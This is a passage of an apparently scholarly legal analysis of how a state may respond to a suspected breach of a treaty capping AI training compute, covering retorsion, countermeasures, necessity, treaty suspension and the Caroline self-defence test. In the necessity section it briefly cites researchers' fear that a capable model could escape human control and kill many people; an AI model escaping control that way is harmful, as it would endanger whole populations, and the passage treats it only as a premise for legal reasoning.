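A state needs none of these justifications for an act that breaks no obligation. Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act "retorsion". A state may expel diplomats, end voluntary aid or stop selling a product that it never promised to sell. It does not have to show an earlier breach, make a demand or produce evidence. If its suspicion was wrong, it owes no reparation, although it may have needlessly damaged its trade and relations.

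An act such as an embargo is retorsion if no agreement forbids it, but it needs a legal excuse if the state has promised open trade. A government that wants to keep the option of retorsion therefore has to be careful about what it promises in trade and cooperation treaties.

### The example: an embargo, a freeze and a cyber operation

State A would probably count as injured if the training run is real. The treaty resembles a disarmament treaty, because each party stays below 10^24 FLOP on the understanding that the others do too. B could reply that a run slightly above the limit does not radically change anyone's position. A's argument becomes stronger as the run grows.

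Timing matters more for countermeasures than it did in court. Any countermeasure in the first 35 hours would be anticipatory and therefore unlawful. Suppose A learns from its defector that the whole cluster started training on Monday morning. The run would have passed the limit by Wednesday morning, so A could avoid acting too early by waiting two days. But waiting would not protect A if the defector was wrong and the chips only run existing models.

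A must also demand that B stop the run, which it can do in one message. If warning B would allow the company to move money or disconnect its machines, A can then act at once under Article 52(2) and send the notice afterwards.

A could begin with a chip embargo. If A never promised to sell chips to B, the embargo is retorsion and A can impose it on the first day. But if a bilateral trade agreement forbids A to restrict exports, B must actually have breached an obligation before A can impose the embargo, and A has to lift it once B complies. If both states belong to the World Trade Organization, they must also take trade disputes through its procedures and obtain authorisation before retaliating. It is unsettled whether a member may break trade rules in response to the breach of an unrelated treaty, although a security exception might give A a separate defence. An embargo would also work slowly,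 because the company already has its 20,000 chips.

Freezing assets is faster and easy to reverse. A could freeze money belonging to B's government if an agreement with B would otherwise require A to release it. Freezing the company's own money is harder to justify, because A accuses B of failing to prevent the run and does not claim that the company acted for B. If an investment treaty gives the company its own rights, B's breach would not excuse A for violating them, as *Corn Products* shows.

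A cyber operation could stop the run directly. Dias considers this arguably lawful, although Article 49 refers only to inducing the other state to comply. The operation would have to stay below the threshold of force, and it is hard to say where that threshold lies for sabotage. Pausing the suspected training job would be easier to defend than shutting down the whole building, which would also cut off customers who use existing models. Erasing the model would be hardest to defend because A could not restore it.

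A might instead hack the data centre only to copy its logs. This would not be a countermeasure, because its purpose is to find out whether B is in breach, not to make B comply. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) explains that states disagree about whether A would need an excuse at all. France and the African Union hold that a state violates another state's sovereignty whenever it accesses computer systems on that state's territory without authorisation. Most Western states require physical damage, loss of function or interference with government functions, so they might consider copying the logs lawful. Britain does not accept that a separate rule of sovereignty applies to such operations.

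If A sues B at the ICJ, A may keep its countermeasures in place while the run continues, although the Court could order provisional measures that make them unnecessary. Once the company finishes the run, A must suspend them while the case is before the Court, even if A still wants B to have the model deleted. The parties may disagree about whether the run has ended, and A cannot check this from outside the building.

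If A acted on a mistaken suspicion, it would have to pay for the damage. At the rental price used earlier, a cyber operation that disabled the whole cluster for ten days would cost the company about $9.6 million in lost rent. A would also owe compensation for losses caused by an unlawful embargo or freeze, and B could take countermeasures against A until it paid. The risk of such a mistake is serious given A's present evidence. A treaty duty to hand over usage logs on request would reduce it, because A could then respond to a refusal without having to prove its suspicion, as with the assessment clause.

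If B never joined the treaty, A can only use retorsion unless it can identify another obligation that B has broken. If B is bound but no court has jurisdiction, A may take countermeasures on its own assessment and keep them in place until B complies. B can then deny any breach and retaliate, and no judge can decide which of them is right.

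## Necessity as an excuse for breaking an obligation

A countermeasure is lawful only if the other state has already broken an obligation. Necessity depends on a peril instead, so it can excuse a state for breaking an obligation owed to a state that has done nothing wrong. *Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) describes the state that bears the breach as the "less imperilled" one. State A could therefore plead necessity during the first 35 hours of the suspected training run, before the company has passed the limit, or against a State B that never joined the treaty. A would have to prove that the danger was real and that it had no other way to avert it.

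Governments have abused this excuse, as Germany did in August 1914 when it invoked necessity to justify invading neutral Belgium and Luxembourg. The ILC therefore worded Article 25 of its 2001 articles to prohibit a state from invoking necessity unless it meets every condition. Article 25 does not require the state to warn anyone or negotiate first, so a government can act within hours. But the ICJ has held that the state is not the sole judge of whether it met the conditions, and a court with jurisdiction may review the decision years later.

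### What Article 25 requires

The threatened interest must be essential, but it need not be the state's survival. The ILC's commentary in the United Nations collection gives environmental protection and the safety of civilians as examples of essential interests. The interest may also belong to the international community as a whole.

A state that pleads necessity must establish objectively that it faces a grave and imminent peril. In 1912 arbitrators considered the Ottoman Empire's claim that its poor finances excused its late payment of a debt to Russia. They accepted the principle but thought it a "manifest exaggeration" to say that paying six million francs would have endangered the empire.

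Breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect the interest. Any lawful alternative defeats the plea, including working with other states or through international organisations, even if it costs more or is less convenient. In its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, the ICJ was not convinced that building the wall along the chosen route was Israel's only means of protecting itself. The state must also do no more than is strictly necessary.

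The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state owed the obligation, or of the international community. The ILC's test is a reasonable assessment of all the interests involved, not only the acting state's view of them.

Finally, a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the situation. Some obligations also exclude the plea, such as rules on the conduct of war that states wrote with emergencies in mind.

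### Hungary's fears for the Danube

The International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of these conditions in the *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build a joint system of dams on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. A power plant at Gabčíkovo, in Czechoslovakia, would release water twice a day, when demand for electricity peaked. A second dam at Nagymaros, in Hungary, would even out the surges downstream.

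In February 1989 the two governments agreed to finish the project 15 months sooner than planned. Three months later, after intense criticism at home, Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros, and in October it abandoned the dam. By then the Gabčíkovo part of the system was almost finished.

Hungary pleaded a "state of ecological necessity". It feared that groundwater levels would fall, that the wildlife of the river and its floodplain would die out, and that the wells supplying two-thirds of Budapest's water would yield less and dirtier water. Slovakia, which had taken Czechoslovakia's place in the dispute, replied that Hungary was exaggerating and that engineers could have solved most of the problems, for instance by releasing more water into the old riverbed.

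In June 1989 a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences called the risk unacceptable, but admitted that it did not know enough about the consequences and could not say for certain that the damage would occur.

The International Court of Justice had "no difficulty" in accepting that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest, but it rejected the plea of necessity. The Court held that uncertainty alone, however serious, could not establish a peril. Hungary also had other ways to protect itself. It could have purified river water for Budapest, though at a higher cost, and it was still negotiating with Czechoslovakia, which had offered in October 1989 to limit or give up the peak releases.

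The judges added that Hungary could not have relied on necessity in any case, because it had helped cause the situation. Even if the plea had succeeded, it would have excused Hungary only temporarily, since necessity does not end a treaty. The judges ordered Hungary to compensate Slovakia for the damage caused by abandoning the works, and Slovakia to compensate Hungary for the diversion of the river.

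Nagy (2022), one of Hungary's counsel, suggests that the Court might have decided differently if states had accepted principles such as precaution by 1997. That is possible, but none of the later advisory opinions on precaution lets a state break an obligation to another state because of an uncertain danger.

### Why imminence is mostly about certainty

The Court equated imminence with "immediacy" or "proximity", which is close to its everyday meaning. But it added that a peril in the distant future can also count as imminent once the state establishes that it is "certain and inevitable".

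Suppose a dam will certainly ruin a city's wells in thirty years, and the city can save them only by stopping construction now. The city would gain nothing by waiting, so the peril can be imminent today. If the dam might ruin the wells next month, but probably will not, the peril is close in time and still not imminent in the Court's sense. The distinction makes sense for an excuse that works against innocent states. Where harm is merely possible, a state that waits may discover that it never needed to break its promise. (Imminence has a different role in the law on armed attacks.)

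A state pleading necessity could never show that a peril was "certain" if the word meant beyond any doubt, because nobody can prove a future event that way. In its 2001 commentary, the International Law Commission accepts "a measure of uncertainty about the future", provided that the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A well-founded forecast may therefore excuse the state even if the danger later fades, whereas a state that takes a countermeasure has no such protection if its assessment proves wrong.

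### The Torrey Canyon

The *Torrey Canyon* incident comes closest to an accepted case of necessity. In March 1967 the Liberian oil tanker ran aground on rocks off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and spilled large amounts of oil that threatened the English coast. After several attempts to deal with the oil failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the oil still on board, and no state protested.

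The facts fit Article 25 unusually well. The oil was already in the sea, so nobody had to predict a spill. Britain had tried other means first, and Liberia lost little because the ship was already a wreck.

The case is a weaker precedent than it looks, though, because Britain never gave a legal justification and only stressed the extreme danger. Other governments' silence therefore shows that they tolerated the bombing, not that they agreed on a rule. States later adopted a convention on intervening against ships that threaten serious oil pollution, which gave coastal states a firmer basis for acting than a general excuse of necessity.

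### Two rulings on one Argentine crisis

Two arbitral tribunals reached opposite conclusions on whether necessity excused Argentina's conduct during its economic collapse. In the 1990s, American companies had invested in Argentine gas utilities on the understanding that the utilities could charge tariffs calculated in dollars. Argentina ended that arrangement when its economy collapsed. Two of the investors, CMS and LG&E, then brought claims under a 1991 investment treaty between Argentina and the United States.

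| Question | CMS (2005) | LG&E (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Did Argentina have other ways to respond? | Yes | No |
| Did it contribute substantially to the crisis? | Yes, through its policies since the 1980s | No |
| Was it excused? | No | Yes, from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003 |
| Who bore the losses from that period? | Argentina | The investor |

The tribunals differed partly because the treaty had its own emergency clause, Article XI, which allowed measures necessary for public order or a party's "essential security interests". The LG&E tribunal based its decision on that clause and used Article 25 only as support. The CMS tribunal first rejected the plea under Article 25 and then found that the clause did not excuse Argentina either. In 2007 a review committee criticised the CMS tribunal for treating the two tests as the same, but left the damages award in force.

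The tribunals also judged the same facts differently. A government facing a crisis almost always has several possible policies, so the plea can hardly ever succeed if "only way" is read strictly. The LG&E tribunal asked whether Argentina needed a broad emergency response, and did not reject the plea just because other economic programmes were possible. Most crises have both domestic and foreign causes, as the CMS tribunal acknowledged, so much depends on how large the state's contribution must be before a tribunal calls it substantial. A state that acts in an emergency cannot reliably predict which approach a tribunal will take.

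### Who pays under Article 27

A state with a valid plea must start performing its obligation again as soon as the peril ends. It may also have to pay for the harm it caused. Article 27 leaves open "the question of compensation for any material loss", and the ILC expects the states concerned to agree on whether any is due and how much. The ILC allowed for compensation because a state could otherwise protect itself at the expense of an innocent neighbour. In the Danube case, Hungary acknowledged that it would owe compensation even if its plea succeeded.

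The Argentine tribunals also disagreed about whether a state that successfully pleads necessity must pay compensation. The CMS tribunal thought that Argentina would owe compensation even if its plea succeeded, and that a tribunal should set the amount if the parties could not agree. The LG&E tribunal read Article 27 as leaving the question open and left the investor to bear its losses. A state that relies on necessity may therefore have to pay compensation even if its plea succeeds.

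### Can necessity excuse the use of force?

Necessity cannot excuse aggression. Under Article 26 of the ILC's articles, a state cannot rely on necessity or any other such excuse if it breaches a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may not depart from it even by treaty. The ILC lists the prohibition of aggression among these norms, along with the prohibitions of genocide, slavery and torture.

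Lawyers disagree about whether necessity can excuse small-scale force, such as a brief raid to destroy a dangerous installation. Supporters note that the ILC's list of peremptory norms includes the ban on aggression, not a ban on every use of force. If only aggression breaches a peremptory norm, Article 26 does not rule out a plea of necessity for a minor operation. Supporters can add that a strict ban might force a state to accept a disaster that one limited strike would have prevented. The ILC declined to settle the question in its 1980 commentary.

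Opponents regard the whole prohibition on force as peremptory. They also argue that the UN Charter already provides two exceptions, self-defence and Security Council authorisation, and that a third would let states avoid the limits on both, so that a state could bomb another that had neither attacked nor threatened anyone. The ILC's 2001 commentary partly supports them. It says that Article 25 is not meant to cover conduct that the rules on force already regulate, and it leaves the legality of unauthorised humanitarian intervention to those rules.

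Past practice offers little support for the view that necessity can excuse some armed operations abroad. Belgium invoked necessity when it sent troops to the Congo in 1960, but the Security Council did not discuss the intervention in those terms. The *Torrey Canyon* bombing involved explosives but no attack on another state's territory. The safer view is that a state cannot rely on Article 25 to excuse any armed operation in another country.

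### The example: a danger that experts dispute

State A wants to stop the suspected run with a cyber operation that pauses the training job and stays below the threshold of force. If the operation would violate B's sovereignty, A needs an excuse. The safety of A's population is clearly an essential interest, so A and B would dispute the other conditions for necessity.

**Is the peril grave?** Some AI researchers believe that a sufficiently capable model could escape human control and cause deaths on a very large scale. If they are right, the peril is grave. But showing that the run exceeds the limit is not enough to establish this, because earlier models trained above the limit caused no disaster. A would have a stronger argument if it relied on how large the run could become if it continued for months.

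Exceeding the limit breaches the treaty, but it does not by itself show that a catastrophe is imminent. A would have to establish that the company is training a model, that the model would be dangerous, and that nobody would contain it. Suppose A puts the first at 70%, the second at 20% if the first is true, and the third at 50% if both are true. The probability of disaster is then 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 7%.

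A government might reasonably find a 7% risk of catastrophe intolerable, but at that probability the catastrophe is nowhere near "certain and inevitable". A could argue that extreme gravity should make up for low probability, as it does when a court decides how much care a state must take to prevent environmental harm. The Danube ruling makes this argument difficult, because the judges found Hungary's perils insufficiently established, however grave they might be. Like the Hungarian Academy, A's experts would have serious concerns but no firm prediction.

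**Is the operation the only way?** A could first ask B for the logs, propose a neutral inspection, seek provisional measures or take the matter to the Security Council. If the run has already passed the limit, A may also be able to take lawful countermeasures. A would have to show that none of these could work in time. Waiting could help A's case, because a larger run makes the danger more credible, but it could also hurt it, because A would have had time to try the alternatives. A's case would be strongest if B had refused every request and the model was nearly finished.

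Under this condition, a chip embargo that breaks a trade agreement would probably not qualify as necessity, because it would not stop the company from using the chips it already has. Pausing the job could avert the peril. Shutting down the whole building would go further than necessary, and could seriously impair an essential interest of B if hospitals or power companies depended on the models running there. B could also argue that A contributed to the danger if A had knowingly approved the sale of the chips for training.

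A would very probably fail on its present evidence. It might succeed if tests showed that the company's model was already attacking computer networks, the company had lost control of it, and B could not or would not intervene. The harm would then already be under way, as it was with the oil from the *Torrey Canyon*.

If the chips only run existing models, the plea fails and A owes full reparation, as it would for a mistaken countermeasure. The ILC's allowance for uncertainty is unlikely to help A, because it covers uncertainty about future events, whereas A would have been wrong about what the company was doing at the time. If the danger was real and A met every condition, B could still ask for compensation, although its claim would be weaker if it had knowingly let the company break the treaty.

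The analysis is much the same if B never joined the treaty. If no court has jurisdiction, A can act on its own assessment, but B may reject A's plea of necessity, treat the operation as a breach and respond with countermeasures.

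## Suspending a treaty for a suspected breach

A successful plea of necessity excuses a state only while the peril lasts, and the treaty remains in force. If the other side has seriously violated the treaty, a state may instead suspend it and owes nothing under it until the suspension ends. The main rules on suspension are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States and India have not joined the Convention, but much of it binds them as customary law.

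### Who may suspend after a material breach

Article 60 of the Convention defines a material breach as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The second definition depends on the importance of the provision rather than the size of the violation, so, read literally, it covers even a small violation of an essential provision. Some lawyers therefore add that the violation must itself be significant, although the text does not require this.

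If a treaty has only two parties, a material breach by one entitles the other to suspend or end it, in whole or in part. The rules for treaties with more parties are stricter.

| Who may act | What they may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| All the other parties together | Suspend or end the treaty, either with the defaulting state or among everyone | They agree unanimously |
| A party that the breach specially affects | Suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state | It shows the special effect |
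| Any party except the defaulting state | Suspend the treaty with respect to itself, towards everyone | A material breach by one party radically changes every party's position |

The last row covers Article 60(2)(c), which the drafters wrote with disarmament treaties in mind. Suppose five states promise to keep no chemical weapons, and one secretly builds a stockpile. Another party cannot rearm against only that state, because every weapon it makes also breaks its promise to the remaining three. It must either stay disarmed or suspend the treaty towards everyone. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the 1966 text on which governments based the Convention, would let it suspend the treaty without first getting the others' agreement.

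This protects the law-abiding parties but puts the treaty at risk, since one breach gives each of them the same right to stop complying. A state cannot use Article 60 to suspend the protection of individuals in humanitarian treaties, and a treaty's own rules on breach still apply.

### Three months' notice, and what follows an objection

Under Article 65, a state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the other parties in writing of the measure it proposes and its reasons. It must then wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". If no party objects in that time, it may go ahead.

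The Convention does not define special urgency. The exception shortens the wait, but the state must still give notice and there must still be a material breach.

If another party objects, the parties must look for a peaceful solution, such as negotiation, mediation or a court case. If they find none within twelve months, a party to the Convention may start conciliation through the UN Secretary-General. The conciliators have another year to report, and their report is not binding.

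Article 65 does not say whether a state may suspend the treaty while the objection is unresolved. If it must wait, a guilty state can block the suspension merely by objecting, and where no court has jurisdiction the delay may never end. If it need not wait, the duty to seek a solution does little to protect an innocent party, which may lose the benefit of the treaty before anyone has examined the charge. A state that cannot wait may do better to take a countermeasure, which is not subject to the three-month rule.

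### Can suspicion ever be enough?

Under Article 60, a state can suspend a treaty only if a breach has actually occurred, however reasonable its suspicion. Suspicion is enough only to start the procedure, because Article 65 requires the state to notify a "claim", not to prove it in advance. If the accused state then stayed silent for three months, the other could suspend the treaty without having proved anything, but an accused state will nearly always object. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, the Convention lets a state "invoke" a breach as a ground for suspension so that it cannot simply declare the treaty ended.

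A state does not always need a court ruling before suspending a treaty for breach, as the ICJ's *Namibia* opinion (1971) shows. South Africa had governed Namibia, then called South West Africa, under a League of Nations mandate since 1920. In 1966 the UN General Assembly ended the mandate because South Africa had disavowed its obligations. South Africa objected that a political body could not make such a finding. The Court replied that this would leave no remedy against fundamental breaches. It treated the Assembly's decision as the use of a general right to end a treaty for material breach, which exists even where the treaty does not mention it. It also said that Article 60 largely codified customary law.

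The opinion helps a state that wants to act without waiting for judges, but it is less helpful to a state that lacks evidence of a breach, because South Africa openly refused UN supervision and applied apartheid in the territory by law. The judges considered further factual evidence on apartheid unnecessary.

In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the Court held that Hungary had tried to end its treaty with Czechoslovakia on the Danube dams before Czechoslovakia had breached it. Hungary gave notice on 19 May 1992, with effect from 25 May, partly because Czechoslovakia was building works to divert the river. There was plentiful evidence of the works, but the Court held that building them did not violate the treaty and that Czechoslovakia committed its breach only in October, when it diverted the water. Hungary had therefore acted prematurely, on six days' notice and before it had suffered any injury.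 The judges held by eleven votes to four that the treaty had survived, and added that Hungary had prejudiced its right to end the treaty by breaking it first.

Czechoslovakia had been open about the purpose of the works, but Hungary still could not rely on a breach that had not yet happened. A suspected future breach therefore cannot satisfy Article 60, since even a nearly certain one does not.

Greece failed for a different reason in the *Interim Accord* case (2011). In 1995 it had promised not to object if its northern neighbour, now North Macedonia, sought to join international organisations under the provisional name "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". In 2008 Greece objected to the neighbour joining NATO. When the neighbour sued, Greece argued that the neighbour's own breaches would have entitled it to suspend its promise. The Court found only one breach: in 2004 an army unit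 had used a symbol that the accord prohibited. The Court did not consider this a material breach, and found that Greece had not shown that its 2008 objection was a response to it.

Article 65 allows a state to raise a breach for the first time in answer to a complaint. But the *Interim Accord* ruling suggests that judges will look for signs that the breach was the state's real reason for acting at the time. A state that acts on a suspicion should therefore record exactly what it suspects and what it is doing in response.

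### The INF Treaty: suspension on disputed intelligence

No court examined the suspension of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the best-known recent case of an arms control treaty being suspended. The treaty prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing such a missile.

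The United States inferred the breach from two kinds of test. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said that Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres. The treaty allowed such tests for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. He said Russia had then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. He argued that together the tests had given Russia a mobile missile with a prohibited range.

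Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the launcher and a missile container to foreign officers. The United States dismissed the display because nobody can measure a missile's range by looking at it on the ground. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side could use them to settle the matter.

On 4 December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019 it suspended the treaty and gave the six months' notice required for withdrawal. Russia suspended the treaty too. The treaty ended on 2 August, and 16 days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres.

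This is the nearest precedent for suspending a treaty on secret evidence, but it does not establish that suspicion is enough. The United States claimed to know of an actual breach, and its NATO allies endorsed the finding. It also had to rely on the suspension alone for only six months, until its withdrawal took effect, and the suspension did not lead Russia to remove any missiles.

### India and the Indus Waters Treaty

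The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gives India the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water of three western ones. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers within strict design limits. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. The next day India announced that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025) reproduces India's letter of 24 April, in which India also cited population change and its need for clean energy.

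India placed the Indus Waters Treaty in "abeyance", which is not a term in the law of treaties. Völkerrechtsblog's *India, the Indus Waters Treaty and the Limits of Good Faith* nevertheless argued that India's decision "cannot be dismissed as a simple breach". Bar and Bench's *Unilateral Abeyance* explains that Article 60 of the Vienna Convention applies between India and Pakistan only as customary law, because India never signed the convention and Pakistan never ratified it.

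Pakistan already had a case pending against India's Kishenganga and Ratle power plants before a Court of Arbitration formed under the treaty. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague is its secretariat. In June 2025 the arbitrators held that the abeyance did not limit their competence, as Pratap (2026) summarises. The ICJ had taken a similar position in 1972, in a dispute between the same two countries about flights. If suspending a treaty also suspended its disputes clause, no court could check whether the suspension was lawful.

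On 31 August 2026 the arbitrators unanimously held that the treaty remains fully in force. India had declined to take part, so they collected its arguments from letters and public statements. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) sets out how they dealt with each one:

- **Sovereignty** gives no state a right to suspend a treaty on its own, and the Indus treaty does not allow for it either.
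- **Refusing to renegotiate** was not a breach, since the treaty does not oblige either side to negotiate amendments. Pakistan had in any case shown some willingness to talk.
- **Objecting to Indian dams** was not a breach, because the treaty expressly provides for objections and for the settlement of disputes.
- **Terrorism**, even if India's accusation was true, would not be a material breach of a treaty that deals only with the use of water. The arbitrators also found no evidence that it had kept India from building power plants.
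- **Changed circumstances**, such as population growth and climate change, did not meet the strict conditions. Some of the changes were foreseeable in 1960, and others were not central to the parties' consent or did not transform India's obligations.
- **Armed conflict** did not exist between the two countries at the time of the ruling, and a treaty of this kind would stay in operation during one.

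The arbitrators also rejected the abeyance as a countermeasure, partly because it would prevent performance of the treaty from resuming and disable the treaty's dispute settlement procedures.

The ruling on terrorism matters most for states that act on suspicion. The arbitrators did not need to decide whether Pakistan had supported the attackers, because India would have lost on this point even if it had proved that support. The ICJ had already held in the Danube case that a breach can justify ending a treaty only if it is a breach of that treaty, though breaches of other rules may justify countermeasures.

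The arbitrators also ordered interim measures, which Pakistan had requested on 4 March. According to Arab News, India may not pour concrete for Ratle's dam wall or power intake above certain levels until 90 days after a neutral engineer rules on the plant's design, which he should do in July 2027. The order took 180 days, far longer than most of the ICJ's orders.

India rejects both decisions. It argues that the World Bank broke the treaty by appointing arbitrators while the engineer was examining much the same questions. Business Standard's *Indus Waters dispute tests State sovereignty against international law* quotes a former Indian judge who gives this argument some weight, since a tribunal may decide its own jurisdiction but cannot "manufacture consent where none existed". The objection deserves an answer, but it concerns who may judge the suspension and does not give a ground for suspending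 the treaty.

So far the rulings have not changed India's conduct. Ranjan, in *India and Pakistan's water treaty was active for more than six decades*, reports that India has sped up several river projects since announcing the abeyance. Khan (2026), in *The river in between*, reports that Pakistan raised the award in a letter to the UN Security Council and that India dismissed the letter on 22 September.

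### Leaving without proving a breach

Many arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The withdrawing state usually has to describe those events, but it need not prove that anyone broke the treaty, and it normally judges for itself whether the events justify withdrawal. In return, it must give notice and remains bound until the notice period ends.

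| Treaty | Notice | Use of the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea, in 1993 (reversed) and 2003 |
| New START | 3 months | None before it expired in 2026 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States, effective 2002 |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | United States, effective 2019 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | None |

The clause demands little of a withdrawing state. When the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, it explained that the treaty kept it from developing defences against terrorists and hostile states. It did not rely on a Russian breach. Other states may still contest a withdrawal. North Korea reversed its 1993 notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before the notice took effect, then claimed in 2003 that it needed to wait only one more day. Many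 parties do not accept that North Korea ever left the treaty.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes four months' notice of withdrawal for an agreement that limits training by computing power. Companies have built the fastest large data centres in about four months, so if a state outside the agreement bought enough chips to catch up, the parties could leave in time to keep their lead. If no outside state could realistically compete, he would prefer no withdrawal clause.

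Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party may withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The party must give twelve months' notice.

### The example: freeing A without stopping B

The treaty between State A and State B contains little besides the training limit, so a run above 10^24 FLOP would violate an essential provision. B could again object that the excess is too small to matter. If the treaty has other parties, A could rely on Article 60(2)(c), because A cannot exceed the limit toward B while still observing it toward the others.

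A again faces a problem of proof. Under the Danube ruling, A cannot suspend the treaty during the first 35 hours, because filling a building with chips, like building the diversion works, is not yet a breach. After that, A must show that the run took place. It has only one defector as evidence of an activity that B denies, whereas the United States could point to flight tests of a missile that Russia admitted existed.

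If A gave three months' notice on the day the run began, the run could reach about 62 times the limit before A could suspend the treaty. A has a good argument that special urgency justifies shorter notice, but even the six days' notice that Hungary gave would let the run reach about four times the limit. B would object, and the compromissory clause would let it take the suspension to the ICJ.

Even a lawful suspension would only free A from the limit on its own training. It would not stop B's company. It could help B, because suspending a treaty releases both sides from performing it towards each other. B would no longer owe A a duty to stop the run, though it would still owe that duty to any other parties. A countermeasure would leave B bound, and the United States chose a countermeasure when it withheld its New START data.

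Suspension makes sense for A mainly if it fears falling behind. If A instead fears that any model of this size could escape control, its own training run would add to the danger. Article 72 forbids a suspending state from obstructing the treaty's return to operation. B could argue that A does this by training a large model, because the model would still exist after A resumed compliance, though A could offer to delete it.

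If A was wrong about B, its suspension had no legal effect. A's training run above the limit would then be a material breach, and B and every other party could suspend the treaty. A would also owe reparation, though B might find it hard to quantify its loss. A would do much less damage if it announced the suspension but did not start training, although others could still treat the announcement as a repudiation.

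Withdrawal would not require A to prove a breach, but the treaty in the example has no withdrawal clause. If A could leave under Article 56 at all, it would stay bound during the one-year notice period. Even with Finke's four months, the run could reach about 84 times the limit before A was free of the treaty. A would owe nothing if its suspicion later proved false, but the treaty would have lost a party for no reason. A would also lose its right to hold B to the limit.

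If B never joined the treaty, B cannot breach it, so A cannot suspend it on that ground. A might instead claim a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks this rule is likely to apply when an outsider could overtake the parties. But the change must be one the parties did not foresee, and anyone drafting an AI limit today would foresee that an outsider might catch up. If B is bound but no court has jurisdiction, the dispute could go as it did over the INF Treaty, where each side suspended the treaty based on its own account of the facts. Both A and B would then be free to train.

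## Self-defence before an attack and the Caroline test

Suspending a treaty frees a state from its own promises, but does not entitle it to damage anything on another state's territory. A state that wanted to bomb a data centre in another country would need one of the two exceptions to the UN Charter's ban on force, and only self-defence against an armed attack lets it act without the Security Council's authorisation. Governments disagree about whether a state may defend itself before the attack begins, and much of their argument goes back to the case of the Caroline, an American steamboat.

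### The burning of the Caroline

In December 1837, rebels who had failed to overthrow the colonial government of Upper Canada, now part of Ontario, occupied Navy Island in the Niagara River. American sympathisers carried men and supplies to them on the steamer *Caroline*, although the United States was officially neutral. On the night of 29 December, Canadian militia under British authority crossed to the American shore (Waxman 2018, *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*). They drove off the crew, set the ship on fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls. One American, Amos Durfee, died in the raid.

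Britain claimed that the raid was self-defence. In April 1841 Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied in a letter to Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Webster repeated the formula in 1842 to Lord Ashburton, a British envoy. Ashburton accepted the standard, insisted that the raid had met it, and regretted that Britain had not apologised at the time. Webster let the matter rest, although the two governments had not agreed on whether the raid met the standard.

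By "instant", Webster meant that the raiders could not have waited even for daylight. "Overwhelming" refers to the severity of the danger, so a nuisance on the border would not be enough, however sudden. To show that it had no choice of means, Britain had to explain why it could not have warned the people on board, or seized the ship instead of burning her. "No moment for deliberation" is the hardest part to take literally, because the officers had planned the raid. It makes more sense as a requirement that there was no time to turn to the American authorities first.

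Webster also limited the response. Even if the necessity was real, the raiders must have done nothing unreasonable or excessive, because necessity sets the limit of what it justifies. Lawyers now call these two requirements necessity and proportionality. (Necessity in this sense is a condition of self-defence, separate from the general excuse for breaking an obligation.)

Kearley, in *Raising the Caroline*, observes that writers often treat Webster's 1841 letter as the source of the general rule on self-defence. The judges at Nuremberg used its formula in 1946 when they rejected Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing. But the incident is an awkward precedent for striking first, because Britain could say that it was responding to an attack in progress. The rebels on Navy Island had already fired on the Canadian shore, and the *Caroline* was supplying them.

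### What the UN Charter changed

In 1837 a state could lawfully go to war for almost any reason, so Webster's formula mattered only for the use of force in peacetime. The UN Charter ended that freedom in 1945. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace.

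In *Nicaragua* (1986) the ICJ reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest forms of force, so a state can suffer unlawful force and still have no right to respond with force.

A state that relies on Article 51 makes the first decision itself, often within hours, and must then report to the Security Council. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) states that the burden of justifying the force falls unequivocally on the state that used it.

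### How early may a state act?

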